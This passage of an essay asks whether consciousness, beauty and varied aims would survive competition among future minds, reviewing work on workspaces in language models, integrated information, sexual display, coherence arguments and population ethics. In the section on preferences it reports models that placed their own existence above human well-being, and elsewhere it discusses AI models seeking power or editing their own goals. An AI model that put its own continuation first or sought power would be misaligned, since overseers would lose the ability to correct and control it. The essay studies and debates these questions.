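A being is conscious if it has experiences that feel like something, such as tasting coffee or having a toothache. Scientists disagree about what produces experience, and their theories have different implications for whether consciousness would survive competition.

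The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) describe the version they helped to develop. The brain has many specialised processors, which recognise faces or keep the body upright without awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the processors can use it. A person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and combine it with other thoughts. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than having it in this workspace. If they are right, any competitor that needs a workspace will be conscious, and consciousness will disappear only if something more efficient can do the workspace's job.

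Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, makes consciousness depend on physical structure. Its measure, Φ, is roughly how much less the parts of a system would constrain one another if it were cut in two at its weakest point. A circuit in which signals travel only one way scores zero. Supporters of the theory argue that an ordinary computer has almost no consciousness either, whatever program it runs, so a perfect simulation of a person's brain would talk like that person but feel almost nothing. If they are right, competitors who moved to such machines would lose nearly all their experience while keeping their abilities.

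The price of hardware might reverse this. An engineer can replace a circuit that loops its signals a thousand times with a one-way circuit that behaves identically, but this takes roughly a thousand copies of the original. Ordinary computers avoid this duplication by storing intermediate results in memory. If chips with brain-like loops used less electricity, competitors would adopt them to save money, and on Tononi's theory some of those chips might be conscious as a side effect.

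Other researchers think only living things can be conscious. If they are right, digital competitors would feel nothing, though brains might still outperform them at some tasks if living cells do something useful that chips can't copy.

Consciousness could also be a by-product, like the redness of blood, in which case selection would have no direct effect on it. It would be widespread in the future if it accompanies all complicated thought, but would disappear along with neurons if it accompanies only them. William James objected in 1890 that pleasure and pain match what helps and harms animals too well for feelings to have no effects. Burns hurt and food is pleasant, but if feelings had no effects, burns could just as easily have been pleasant. This is a reason to think that experience affects how animals behave, though a substitute that uses fewer resources might still exist.

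Experiments have not shown which theory is correct. In 2025 a group that included supporters of both the workspace theory and Tononi's published a joint test on 256 people, in which some predictions of each theory failed.

### A workspace that nobody designed

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a workspace inside Claude, a language model that their employer, Anthropic, develops. A language model turns text into lists of numbers and changes these lists in a series of layers, the last of which determines the next word. For every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues worked out which pattern of activity in an earlier layer would make the model more likely to say it, either next or later on. If *h* is the list at that layer and *z* the list at the last one, they calculated

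*J* = average of ∂*z*/∂*h*

over many positions in a thousand texts. Averaging picks out patterns that the model can generally put into words, as opposed to patterns that happen to affect the wording of one text.

These patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but its reasoning depends heavily on them. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" became active, although the word was not in the text. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In a test of 50 two-step questions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, similar swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time.

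The model doesn't seem to need the patterns for routine work. In another test, the researchers gave it a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

This arrangement appeared during Claude's training, though nobody built it in. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that learning systems converge on it under the right pressures. Dehaene and Naccache likewise suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible thinking.

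In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives a reason to expect something like this. Nanda, who replicated the main results on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, points out that a model processing the name "Michael Jordan" retrieves basketball and Chicago before it is clear which fact it will need, so it helps to store both in a form that many circuits can read. If a hundred circuits produce information and a hundred others use it, a private format for every pair would require 10,000 formats. With a shared format, all 200 circuits need only one.

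This is fairly good evidence that a shared memory is efficient, but weaker evidence that any intelligence would develop one, because language models learn from human writing and may copy the organisation of the minds that produced it. A system that learned without human data would provide more independent evidence.

Writing may also substitute for a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active patterns at each point in the text. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, but it did much worse than a smaller version of Claude at translation and multi-step reasoning. It did much better on school maths problems when it could write out its steps, apparently because the written steps replaced part of what the workspace does. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable to count this writing and rereading as part of the workspace. But then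 a company with a noticeboard would seem to have a workspace too, and few people think that companies have feelings.

Not every competitor would need a workspace, either. People learning to drive think about each gear change, but with practice they hardly notice it. In an economy with little left to discover, competitors could similarly turn most jobs into routines that don't need a workspace. If only one program in a thousand had to deal with surprises, an economy of a billion programs would need at most a million workspaces, and fewer if programs shared them. So on the workspace theory, Carlsmith's locusts would probably feel something while they had rivals to outwit, and perhaps much less afterwards.

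### Does a workspace feel like anything?

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. They studied access consciousness, the philosopher Ned Block's 1995 term for the availability of information for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Block distinguished this from phenomenal consciousness, or experience itself. Dehaene and Naccache expect the distinction to disappear once scientists understand access in enough detail. Even they urge caution about Claude, which has no body and forms no lasting memories of its conversations.

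When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of the workspace, Claude stopped using the language of feeling to describe its own stream of consciousness and wrote in a flat, mechanical way. It wrote the same way about a person who had just opened a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. Because the change affected how Claude wrote about anyone's feelings, we can't infer that it had lost any feelings of its own.

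Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study AI consciousness and wrote one of the commentaries, are not yet convinced that the patterns form a single workspace rather than a collection of separate ones that different circuits use in different ways. They still consider this the most significant evidence of consciousness found by examining a language model's workings, but they raise their estimate only modestly. *J-Space*, an explanation of the work for a wider audience, concludes that it shows neither that Claude has experiences nor that it lacks them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the findings are irrelevant for anyone who accepts Tononi's theory, because they concern Claude's computations and not the hardware.

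### Pain may be as useful as pleasure

Even if consciousness survived, the conscious beings might be miserable. Selection depends on what animals do, regardless of how they feel, and pain keeps them away from fire as effectively as pleasure draws them to food.

Suppose feelings work like a score, with pleasure above zero and pain below it. One mind has three options that feel like 6, 4 and 1, and it picks the 6. Another mind is identical except that everything feels 10 points worse, so its options feel like −4, −6 and −9, and it picks the −4. The two minds always behave alike and are equally fit, but one enjoys its life and the other suffers.

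If the two minds could stop living and score zero, the second would do so and the first would not. Selection would remove minds like the second, but it need not replace them with happy ones, because a mind for which death felt like −20 would carry on just as reliably as a happy one.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that evolution probably produces more suffering than enjoyment, partly because most animals die before they can breed. In 2019 he and Zach Groff reported an error in the argument and concluded that either suffering or enjoyment could predominate. Lasting contentment seems unlikely, because an animal satisfied for life by one meal would starve. But on the simple score model, a designer could raise every feeling by 10 points without making a mind less competitive. If selection favours neither joy nor misery, even a weak preference among the people who build minds could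 determine which prevails.

Language models offer few clues so far. When Gurnee and colleagues made Claude begin an answer that went against its preferences, the pattern for the word "but" became active, though its reply contained no objection. Butlin and colleagues find this striking, but they point out that thinking something is bad doesn't itself feel bad. They add that human pain and emotion seem to involve the body much more than thinking in words does.

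### Why some animals are beautiful

Male long-tailed widowbirds in Kenya grow tails about half a metre long. In an experiment reported in 1982, the zoologist Malte Andersson cut some males' tails to about 14 centimetres and glued the removed feathers to other males, lengthening their tails by about 25 centimetres. He left some males alone, and he cut and reglued the feathers of others to check that the procedure itself made no difference. Females then built the most new nests in the territories of the males with lengthened tails.

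The experiment shows that females prefer long tails, but not why. Bostrom gives the most common explanation for such ornaments, costly signalling. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a fit bird can bear, so it is a reliable sign of fitness to a peahen. Suppose a large tail brings any male extra matings worth 10 points, but its burden subtracts 6 points for a healthy male and 12 for a sickly one. A healthy male gains 4 points by growing a large tail and a sickly one would lose 2, so only healthy males have them.

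The biologist Ronald Fisher had another explanation, which doesn't require the tail to indicate anything. Suppose equal numbers of long-tailed and short-tailed males hatch, and long tails kill a fifth of their owners before they can breed. For every 40 long-tailed survivors there are then 50 short-tailed ones. If a fraction *c* of females mate only with long-tailed males and the rest mate at random, the long-tailed males' share of matings is

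*c* + (1 − *c*) × 40/90.

This is more than half if *c* is above 10%, so long tails spread even though they kill some of the males that have them. The offspring of choosy females tend to inherit both the tail and the taste for it, so the two spread together. This can become a runaway process, in which tails grow until the danger cancels out the attraction.

The ornithologist Richard Prum thinks biologists should treat this kind of arbitrary taste as the default explanation for an ornament until somebody shows that the ornament advertises health. In *The Evolution of Beauty* (2017), he argues that animals choose mates they find beautiful, and that these choices have shaped the ornaments. Many biologists think he underestimates signalling. If choosing takes time or exposes a female to predators, selection should erode her taste unless she gets something in return, such as healthier young. Andersson's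 result is compatible with either view, since females that had evolved to use tails as a sign of health might also be fooled by glued-on feathers.

### Display among minds that can inspect one another

Bostrom considers whether play, or even conscious minds, might survive in future because they advertise other qualities. He gives three reasons for doubt:

- Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and advanced minds may reproduce by copying themselves.
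- Such minds might be able to verify one another's qualities directly. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits and Rolex watches.
- Some displays aren't worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying great quantities of their own wealth.

The second reason is the strongest if display is only a signal. If an honest mind could prove its abilities through a display that used up 6 points or an inspection that used up 1, it would choose the inspection. A mind that insisted on singing instead would end up 5 points worse off each time.

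Inspection won't always be an option, however, because a mind that let a rival read its thoughts might reveal its plans and weaknesses along with its strength. States parade missiles for much the same reason, since a parade shows rivals the weapons without revealing their designs. Display could therefore last longest between minds that distrust each other, where one would also expect the most threatening and wasteful displays.

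If Prum is right, beauty has a better chance of surviving, because an inspection can replace a song that tells the listener something but not one that the listener simply enjoys. The audience doesn't have to be a potential mate either, since flowers attract bees. But somebody must have the taste and devote resources to it. In Fisher's process, a female with the taste benefits by having attractive sons, whereas a mind that copies itself gets no such benefit. Its love of music would survive only if it used very few resources, was a by-product of some useful ability, or was deliberately protected.

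Some beauty takes no extra resources, since snowflakes and spiral galaxies are beautiful without being made to impress anyone. But if nothing has value unless someone experiences it, this beauty would be worth little without conscious beings to enjoy it.

### Play and art

Play helps young animals learn, but minds that can copy skills from one another, like Gwern's robot cats, need much less practice. They would still have to practise anything that no mind had yet mastered. Game-playing programs already practise by playing millions of games against themselves, but as far as anyone knows they don't enjoy the games.

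Art has several uses, and some of them are already served more efficiently by other things. Before writing, people put laws and family histories into verse partly because verse is easier to remember. Writing preserves these records better, but people still write poems. A more efficient substitute removes one reason for keeping an activity, and people may have others. But poetry has lacked this use for only a few thousand years, among people who could usually spare the time, and the people who did practical work such as keeping accounts also liked poems. We can learn little from this, as from ice age art, about minds that can remove their own tastes.

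### Experiments that could help

Dehaene and Naccache have proposed giving language models the tests that scientists use to study consciousness in people. In one test, a person has to connect two events separated by a short gap, which seems to require awareness of the first. The equivalent for Claude is a sequence of words in which the first word determines the last, with unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, suppressing Claude's workspace made its predictions worse when the gap was long but not when the two words were next to each other. Tests like this could establish how closely Claude's workspace resembles a human one, but only people who already accept the workspace theory would take the results as settling whether Claude has experiences.

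The effect of selection is easier to study. Researchers could train many models from scratch, penalise them for using computing power, and keep the ones that score best. They could give some groups constantly changing problems and others the same problems repeatedly. If workspaces persisted only where the problems kept changing, then on the workspace theory consciousness would depend on the world continuing to produce new problems. If models without workspaces did equally well with less computing power even on new problems, the theory would give us little reason to expect consciousness to survive. For Tononi's theory, the most useful measurement would be the resources needed to do the same work on chips with physical loops.

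A similar experiment could test Bostrom's doubts about display. Agents looking for partners could either perform a display that uses a lot of resources or spend resources on an inspection, and the researchers could gradually make inspections more accurate and reduce the resources they require. If agents kept displaying even when inspections were never wrong and required almost no resources, the displays would need to have some function besides conveying information.

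## Whether more capable minds pursue narrower aims

A mind that controlled a galaxy could fill it with many things if it wanted many things, as human beings do. The same person may want a quiet life, a promotion and grandchildren. Some people expect greater intelligence to combine such wants into one consistent goal, but the claim that this goal would also be simple is much stronger.

### What coherence arguments prove

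Coherence arguments start from losses like those of the person with circular preferences about tea, coffee and cocoa, who kept paying for swaps. An agent that can compare any two options, and whose preferences never run in a circle, can rank all its options. If its choices between gambles also meet a few conditions, we can give each outcome *o* a number *U*(*o*) such that the agent always picks the gamble with the highest expected utility,

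Σ *p*(*o*) × *U*(*o*),

where *p*(*o*) is the chance of that outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved this in the 1940s. Suppose tea is worth 10 to an agent, cocoa 4 and coffee 0. It will keep its cocoa if the alternative is a 30% chance of tea and otherwise coffee, but it will give the cocoa up for a 50% chance.

Writers on AI risk often make a stronger claim, that an agent which doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow one plan when a plainly better one was available. Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem proves this. Suppose a woman can't rank a career in music against one in medicine, and an extra £100 on either side doesn't help her decide. She might swap a music job with a £100 bonus for a medical job, then swap that for the same music job without the bonus, and be £100 worse off. But she can avoid this loss, without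 having a single scale of value, by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Some readers replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too strictly.

Saying that an agent maximises something can also be uninformative. A robot that does nothing but spin on the spot is a perfect maximiser if every history of the universe in which it spins scores 1 and every other history scores 0. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has therefore argued that coherence doesn't make an agent goal-directed, in the sense of consistently steering towards certain outcomes. Grace (2021) disagrees in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Such a force could arise because an agent that notices it keeps paying for trades that return it to where it started has a reason to make its preferences consistent.

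Even if Grace is right, the resulting goal need not be simple. The mind that split its resources almost equally among three uses was perfectly coherent, and a mind with a million wishes could be too, provided it had settled how much of each it would give up for the others.

### Do capable models fail in consistent ways?

If AI systems were turning into single-minded optimisers, one might expect their mistakes to become more consistent, since a system with the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by splitting errors into two parts:

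error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 0 and a model outputs 4 half the time and 12 the other half. Its average is 8, so its squared bias is 64. Each answer is 4 away from the average, so the variance is 16 and the total error is 80. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". Here it is 16 ÷ 80, or 20%. A model that output −9 and 9 equally often would have a total error of 81, all of it from variance, so its error-incoherence would be 100%.

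Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety. The researchers generally ran each question at least 30 times. In every setting, errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Those questions are also harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

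The effect of model size was less clear. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. A separate experiment trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models got closer to the target, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn where to go sooner than they learned to keep going there reliably.

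Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for goals that developers train in by mistake. As a model gets better at pursuing its training goal, any difference between that goal and what people wanted remains and could come to account for most of the error.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper measures incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. If a model's variance were 0.001 and its bias 0.000001, nearly all its error would count as incoherent, even though it hardly ever erred and could be extremely good at achieving its aims. RobertM also reads most of the experiments as showing that larger models are equally or more coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the study, replied that greater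 intelligence does not reliably make errors more consistent, and that the effect of task length is very robust. The team accepted that the word "coherence" had misled people and revised its blog post.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that even the effect of length may come from the questions. Perhaps only one or two of a question's four answers have a short plausible argument behind them, while a long one can be found for any of the four. Answers from long attempts would then vary more, regardless of who made the attempts.

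Some of the variance is also easy to remove. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. If a model's error were 10 parts squared bias and 90 parts variance, averaging nine answers would cut the variance to 10 parts and error-incoherence from 90% to 50%. A model acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again, but a mind with thousands of copies could have them vote before it acted. The remaining error would be the bias the copies shared.

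The study also surveyed two groups of people. One ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and the other ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. A commenter on RobertM's post suggested that people call something coherent when its goal is simple and well defined, so they would consider a thermostat more coherent than Google. If so, the survey suggests that people associate intelligence with more complicated aims rather than narrower ones.

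### Models that lose sight of one goal

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested more directly whether models given several goals keep pursuing all of them. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, each did every task ten times, with 100 steps per run. At every step the model saw its full history and a separate score for each goal, then replied with one or two numbers.

| Task | What the model had to do | What went wrong |
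|---|---|---|
| Renewable resource | Harvest food from a stock that regrows faster when it is large | Haiku took too much and GPT-4o mini too little |
| One target level | Keep a quantity near its target despite random changes | Very little |
| Two target levels | Keep two independent quantities near their targets | One rose far beyond its target, or drifted while the model ignored it |
| Two growing totals | Divide up to 10 units a step between two totals with diminishing returns | One total got everything |

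In one run of the third task, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for a few steps, then added more and more to the second quantity. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at a time, and the quantity was 10,984 above its target of 100. The model gained 325 points for that step's consumption and lost about 110,000 for overshooting.

In a run of the fourth task, Haiku divided its units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it gave all ten to the first total at every step. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An even split would have given 615 each, earned about a third more reward from harvesting, and avoided the penalties for imbalance. On the last step, Haiku gained less than one point from harvesting and lost 460 to those penalties.

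This looks very much like the behaviour of a single-objective maximiser, except that the model was not maximising its score. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy their own recent moves, fall back on a general habit of maximising, or have learned in training to add rewards together, which favours putting everything into one goal.

Some of the logs fit the first explanation well. In one run, GPT-4o mini's choices were 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, 3 and 7, 2 and 8, 1 and 9, and finally 0 and 10, where it stayed until the end. In the runaway case, its last few large additions were 310, 315, 320 and 325. A system trained to continue text could easily produce such sequences without having a goal. Researchers could check by hiding the history from the model, since a model can do these tasks well from the current state alone. If the drift disappeared, copying would be the likely cause.

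We also don't know how common the failures were, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose found them by reading the logs and report examples and patterns but no failure rates. In some runs the models did well throughout. A hint in the instructions about balance helped but did not eliminate the failures, and more capable models may not fail this way.

These results and those of Hägele and colleagues could both be right, even though the failures here followed clear patterns. Suppose half of a model's runs end with totals of 1,000 and 0, and the other half with 0 and 1,000, when the best result is 500 each. The average is 500 each, so the bias is zero and the error-incoherence is 100%, yet every run was as one-sided as possible. Copies of the same model could therefore each fix on one thing without all fixing on the same thing. Hägele and colleagues have acknowledged that they did not study whether errors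 are consistent within a run. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes a related complaint, that the measure combines failures with different causes.

### Preferences that fit together

A different approach is to ask models what they prefer. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed these in pairs to 18 open and 5 proprietary models, which had to choose one outcome from each pair. They repeated the questions with the order reversed, so that a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

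They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Because models don't always answer the same way, each outcome has a mean utility *μ* and a spread *σ*, and the chance of preferring *x* to *y* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) ÷ √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve. If the means are equal, the chance is 50%. If *x* is ahead by one unit and the square root is also one, it is about 84%.

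Larger models had firmer preferences, and utilities of this kind described those preferences better. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. A model choosing at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

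Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in these models as they grow. They call some of the values shocking, including cases where a model placed its own existence above human well-being. One objection is that a model forced to choose A or B will give an answer even if it doesn't care about the outcome. Its answers might be consistent because it has learned a consistent picture of what people, or AIs in stories, tend to prefer. The study also relies mainly on stated preferences, which may not match what a model would do over a long task with real consequences.

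If the preferences are real, they still don't look narrow. The larger models ranked a very wide range of outcomes more decisively than the smaller ones did, as one would expect of minds whose many preferences were becoming better organised. A paperclip maximiser would care about other outcomes only as far as they affected the supply of paperclips.

### Amodei and his critics

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that people who predict disaster wrongly assume AI models must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says his company's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex. Models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and they pick up many humanlike motives and characters, or "personas". In his account, later training mostly selects among those personas and does less to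 create a new goal. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out every step from the goal alone.

Amodei still thinks some of the strange behaviour of such models will be coherent, persistent and destructive. He also thinks long-term coherence increases with capability, because longer tasks require it. A model might seek power because it has picked up the personality of a villain, rather than because power would help it achieve anything else.

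Mowshowitz replies in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that this misrepresents the people Amodei is criticising, because power is useful for almost any goal or set of goals. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says people talk about a superintelligence with one desire only because it is easier to explain. Yudkowsky says the result would be the same if it wanted paperclips, staples, giant mechanical clocks and a hundred other things.

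That reply is good on whether people would survive, but less good on whether the universe would be uniform. In Yudkowsky's example, the value of each item levels off at its own rate, so the mind would make a large number of everything on its list, though whichever item levelled off last might take most of the remaining space. A galaxy of clocks and staples would contain more than one kind of thing, though it would hardly be a good outcome.

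Mowshowitz also expects the complexity itself to disappear. He sees it as a way of coping with limitations, and thinks a sufficiently advanced AI would outgrow it and act more or less optimally, as people do when they become very good at something. Strong chess players tend to agree about the best move, but their skill doesn't make them want the same things outside chess or stop loving their children. The comparison supports the idea that skilled minds will use similar methods, but not that each will have fewer aims.

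### Sameness in what models write

Amodei separately worries that AI systems could all go wrong in the same way, because AI companies use similar training methods and most systems may descend from a few base models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) concerns a milder kind of uniformity, models giving similar answers to questions that have no single right answer. It presents this as a long-term threat to human creativity.

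*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examines three of the main hivemind results. The best known is that models asked for a metaphor about time produced only two clusters of answers. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted and clustered the answers, had a language model label what each one compared time to, and found more than two groups. They also object that the similarity between answers was judged against the similarity between answers to unrelated questions. Two poems about the sea will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, even if very different people wrote them. Some extra similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

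There are mathematical reasons to expect some narrowing from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model's answers receive scores and high-scoring answers become more likely. Each answer usually gets its own score, so a hundred copies of the best answer score higher than a hundred different good ones. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If an answer originally had probability *p*₀ and its reward is *r*, the best policy then gives it a probability proportional to

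*p*₀ × exp(*r* ÷ *β*),

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. Take three answers that start out equally likely and have rewards of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98. If *β* is 0.1, they end up at about 37%, 33% and 30%. If *β* is 0.001, the first gets more than 99.99%. The penalty preserves variety here much as diminishing returns did when a mind divided its resources among three uses.

Narrowing can happen even when answers are equally good. In the simplest form of the method, each answer has an internal score that determines its probability, and training changes that score in proportion to

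probability × (reward − average reward).

Suppose two good answers have probabilities of 60% and 20% and earn 1 point each, while a bad answer has the other 20% and earns nothing. The average reward is 0.8. The first answer's score rises by 0.12 and the second's by 0.04, so the more common answer's lead grows even though the two are equally good.

Developers can counter this with a stronger penalty, or by rewarding a group of answers for differing from one another. Users may also be able to counter it. *Artificial Hivemind* concluded that changes at the time of use were not enough and that the remedy had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues found this conclusion unsupported and reported that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity of answers. This suggests that models can still produce some of the variety that their usual answers lack.

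The variety of a model's outputs is weak evidence about the variety of its goals. A model might always compare time to a river because that comparison once scored well, and still have a wide range of preferences. And a mind that cared only about paperclips could write many kinds of poems if it needed to charm different people.

### Minds that redesign themselves

None of the models in these studies could rewrite its own motives, so the results apply only indirectly to minds that can. Much of the breadth that Amodei describes comes from human writing. Later systems might learn less from people and more from practising tasks or from data that earlier systems made, and nobody knows how much of the breadth would survive. Sohl-Dickstein trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligence. That is reasonable while the systems remain similar, but a trend in models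 that people train may not continue once models design their successors.

A mind that tried to make itself coherent would have to decide how its drives should trade off. Suppose it had a hundred drives, including friendship, music and curiosity, and each normally took over in its own circumstances. It could remove circular preferences by adding up its drives with fixed weights, but it would then probably serve only one of them. Giving each drive diminishing returns would also remove circular preferences, and could preserve all hundred drives. Coherence arguments don't favour either method. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that present training favours simple addition, and they propose building diminishing returns into training.

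The mind might also leave its drives inconsistent. One commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that becoming coherent takes effort, and that a very intelligent agent might get more of what it wants by using that effort elsewhere. The commenter also thought that agents with unlimited wants would have more reason to put the effort in early. If so, the most coherent minds might tend to be the greediest, even if coherence doesn't make a mind greedy.

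A useful experiment would give agents several goals with diminishing returns and let them edit their own instructions and train their successors over many generations. Researchers could compare stronger and weaker agents by counting how many of the original goals still received resources at the end. If the number fell as ability rose, while similar agents that could not edit themselves kept all their goals, that would be good evidence that capable minds narrow their own aims. The same experiment could test the prediction that self-modifying systems drift from inherited goals towards a general wish for more options. The agents' resources would need to grow greatly during the experiment, because a mind that wants a few gardens and any number of computers may spend on both until it has enough gardens, and only then spend everything on computers.

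## Whether the best possible future would itself be uniform

An optimiser with good intentions might also make everything alike. Most philosophical theories for comparing populations imply that a universe of identical happy people would be better than one with many kinds of people who were almost as happy. William MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on his work with fellow philosopher Christian Tarsney.

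### Why copies of the best life come out ahead

MacAskill's proof uses two principles that nearly all of these theories accept:

- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same people, and one of them is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is the better world.
- Anonymity: if two worlds contain the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good, whoever those people are.

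Suppose a gardener, a violinist and a chess player all have good lives, but the gardener's is slightly the best.

| World | Who lives there | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | Gardener, violinist, chess player | 10, 9, 8 |
| Improved | Gardener, violinist, chess player | 10, 10, 10 |
| Uniform | Three copies of the gardener | 10, 10, 10 |

Pareto implies that the improved world is better than the varied one, and Anonymity implies that the uniform world is exactly as good as the improved one. The uniform world is therefore better than the varied one. The size of the gap makes no difference, so the uniform world would still be better if the violinist and the chess player were at 9.999.

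The usual theories imply the same conclusion without the middle step, which someone could reject because perhaps no chess player's life could ever reach 10. The three copies have a higher total than the varied group (30 against 27) and a higher average (10 against 9), and they are all equally well off.

Nobody has faced such a clear choice yet, because governments that enforced uniformity have tended to make people worse off. Digital minds could change this. A civilisation could search for the mind that produces the most welfare per unit of resources, then run as many copies of it as possible. The second-best mind would get no resources even if it were only 1% less efficient, just as the second-best use got none in the earlier example, where a mind simply added up the value of its three uses.

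One reader of MacAskill doubted that a uniform best future would consist of copies of a single mind. If friendship makes a life better, and nobody can have much of a friendship with a duplicate of themselves, the best unit to copy might be a whole community or an improved Earth. The reader thought a universe of copied Earths was much less objectionable than a universe of copied people, because the inhabitants of each Earth would have plenty of variety around them and might never learn that the next galaxy contained the same people.

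### The case for hedonium

Some people would welcome a uniform universe because they think the best use of matter is to turn it into pleasure. Carl Shulman introduced the word "hedonium" for matter converted this way in 2012, according to EA Forum's *Hedonium*.

One argument that the best possible future would be uniform starts from how pleasure feels. *Précis of The Feeling of Value* argues that nobody can accurately describe certain experiences without calling them good or bad, so their goodness is part of how they feel. The philosopher G. E. Moore would have replied that "Is pleasure good?" is a real question in a way that "Is pleasure pleasant?" is not. But if the argument is right, and only pleasure is good in itself, then a second copy of a blissful experience is exactly as good as the first, because it feels the same to whoever has it.

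*Hedonium is AI Alignment* assumes moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people care about, and tries to show that its readers would want hedonium if they understood it better. The essay describes devices throughout the universe simulating an enlightened monk at peak bliss. The author expects readers to answer that they know their own wishes and don't want this. A supporter could reply that these readers are imagining how dull the devices would be to look at, when nobody would be looking at them and everyone there would be having the best experience possible.

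Supporters also deny that the idea is too remote to matter. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* argues that a utilitarian can't dismiss a wave of conversion spreading through space just because it lies in the distant future, since pleasure doesn't count for less when it comes later.

A common worry about hedonium is that it need not involve anybody's life going well. At present, pleasure is a fairly good sign of a happy life. *Why I Hope Certain Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-Term Future* argues that pleasure will probably become a bad sign with advanced technology, because engineers will be able to produce it without producing anything like a life. This is an objection to hedonium but not to uniformity, since each copy of the gardener has a full life with friends, work and a garden.

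### An older preference for many kinds

The opposite view, that a fuller range of beings makes a better world, goes back at least to Plato. In his *Timaeus*, the creator makes every kind of living thing because the world would be incomplete without them. Thomas Aquinas thought no single creature could adequately represent God's goodness. He thought an angel was better than a stone, but that a universe of angels and other things was better than one of angels alone. Leibniz wrote in 1710 that nobody would call it reasonable to fill a library with a thousand fine copies of Virgil. The historian Arthur Lovejoy traced this idea in 1936 and named it the principle of plenitude.

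These writers were mostly trying to explain why a perfect God had made fleas and stones as well as angels, so they valued a range of beings and not only a range of happy lives. Their God also had unlimited resources and so, as MacAskill points out about a modern version of the idea, could create one more kind of creature without giving up anything better. A preference for variety is much harder to defend in a civilisation with a fixed number of stars, because it has to give up something better to get that variety.

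### The Saturation View

MacAskill's proposal is that each additional near-duplicate adds less value than the one before, and that the total for any one kind can never exceed a limit. In a toy case, let *n* copies of one kind of life be worth

1 − (½)ⁿ.

Ten copies of the best kind are then worth 0.999. Ten lives of ten different kinds are worth ½ each, or 5 altogether.

The toy case exaggerates how fast copies lose value. MacAskill thinks two blissful copies are almost twice as good as one, and prefers a formula under which value grows in nearly a straight line until the copies become extremely numerous. One of his examples is

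*φ*(*x*) = *x* ÷ (1 + *x*¹⁰)^(1/10),

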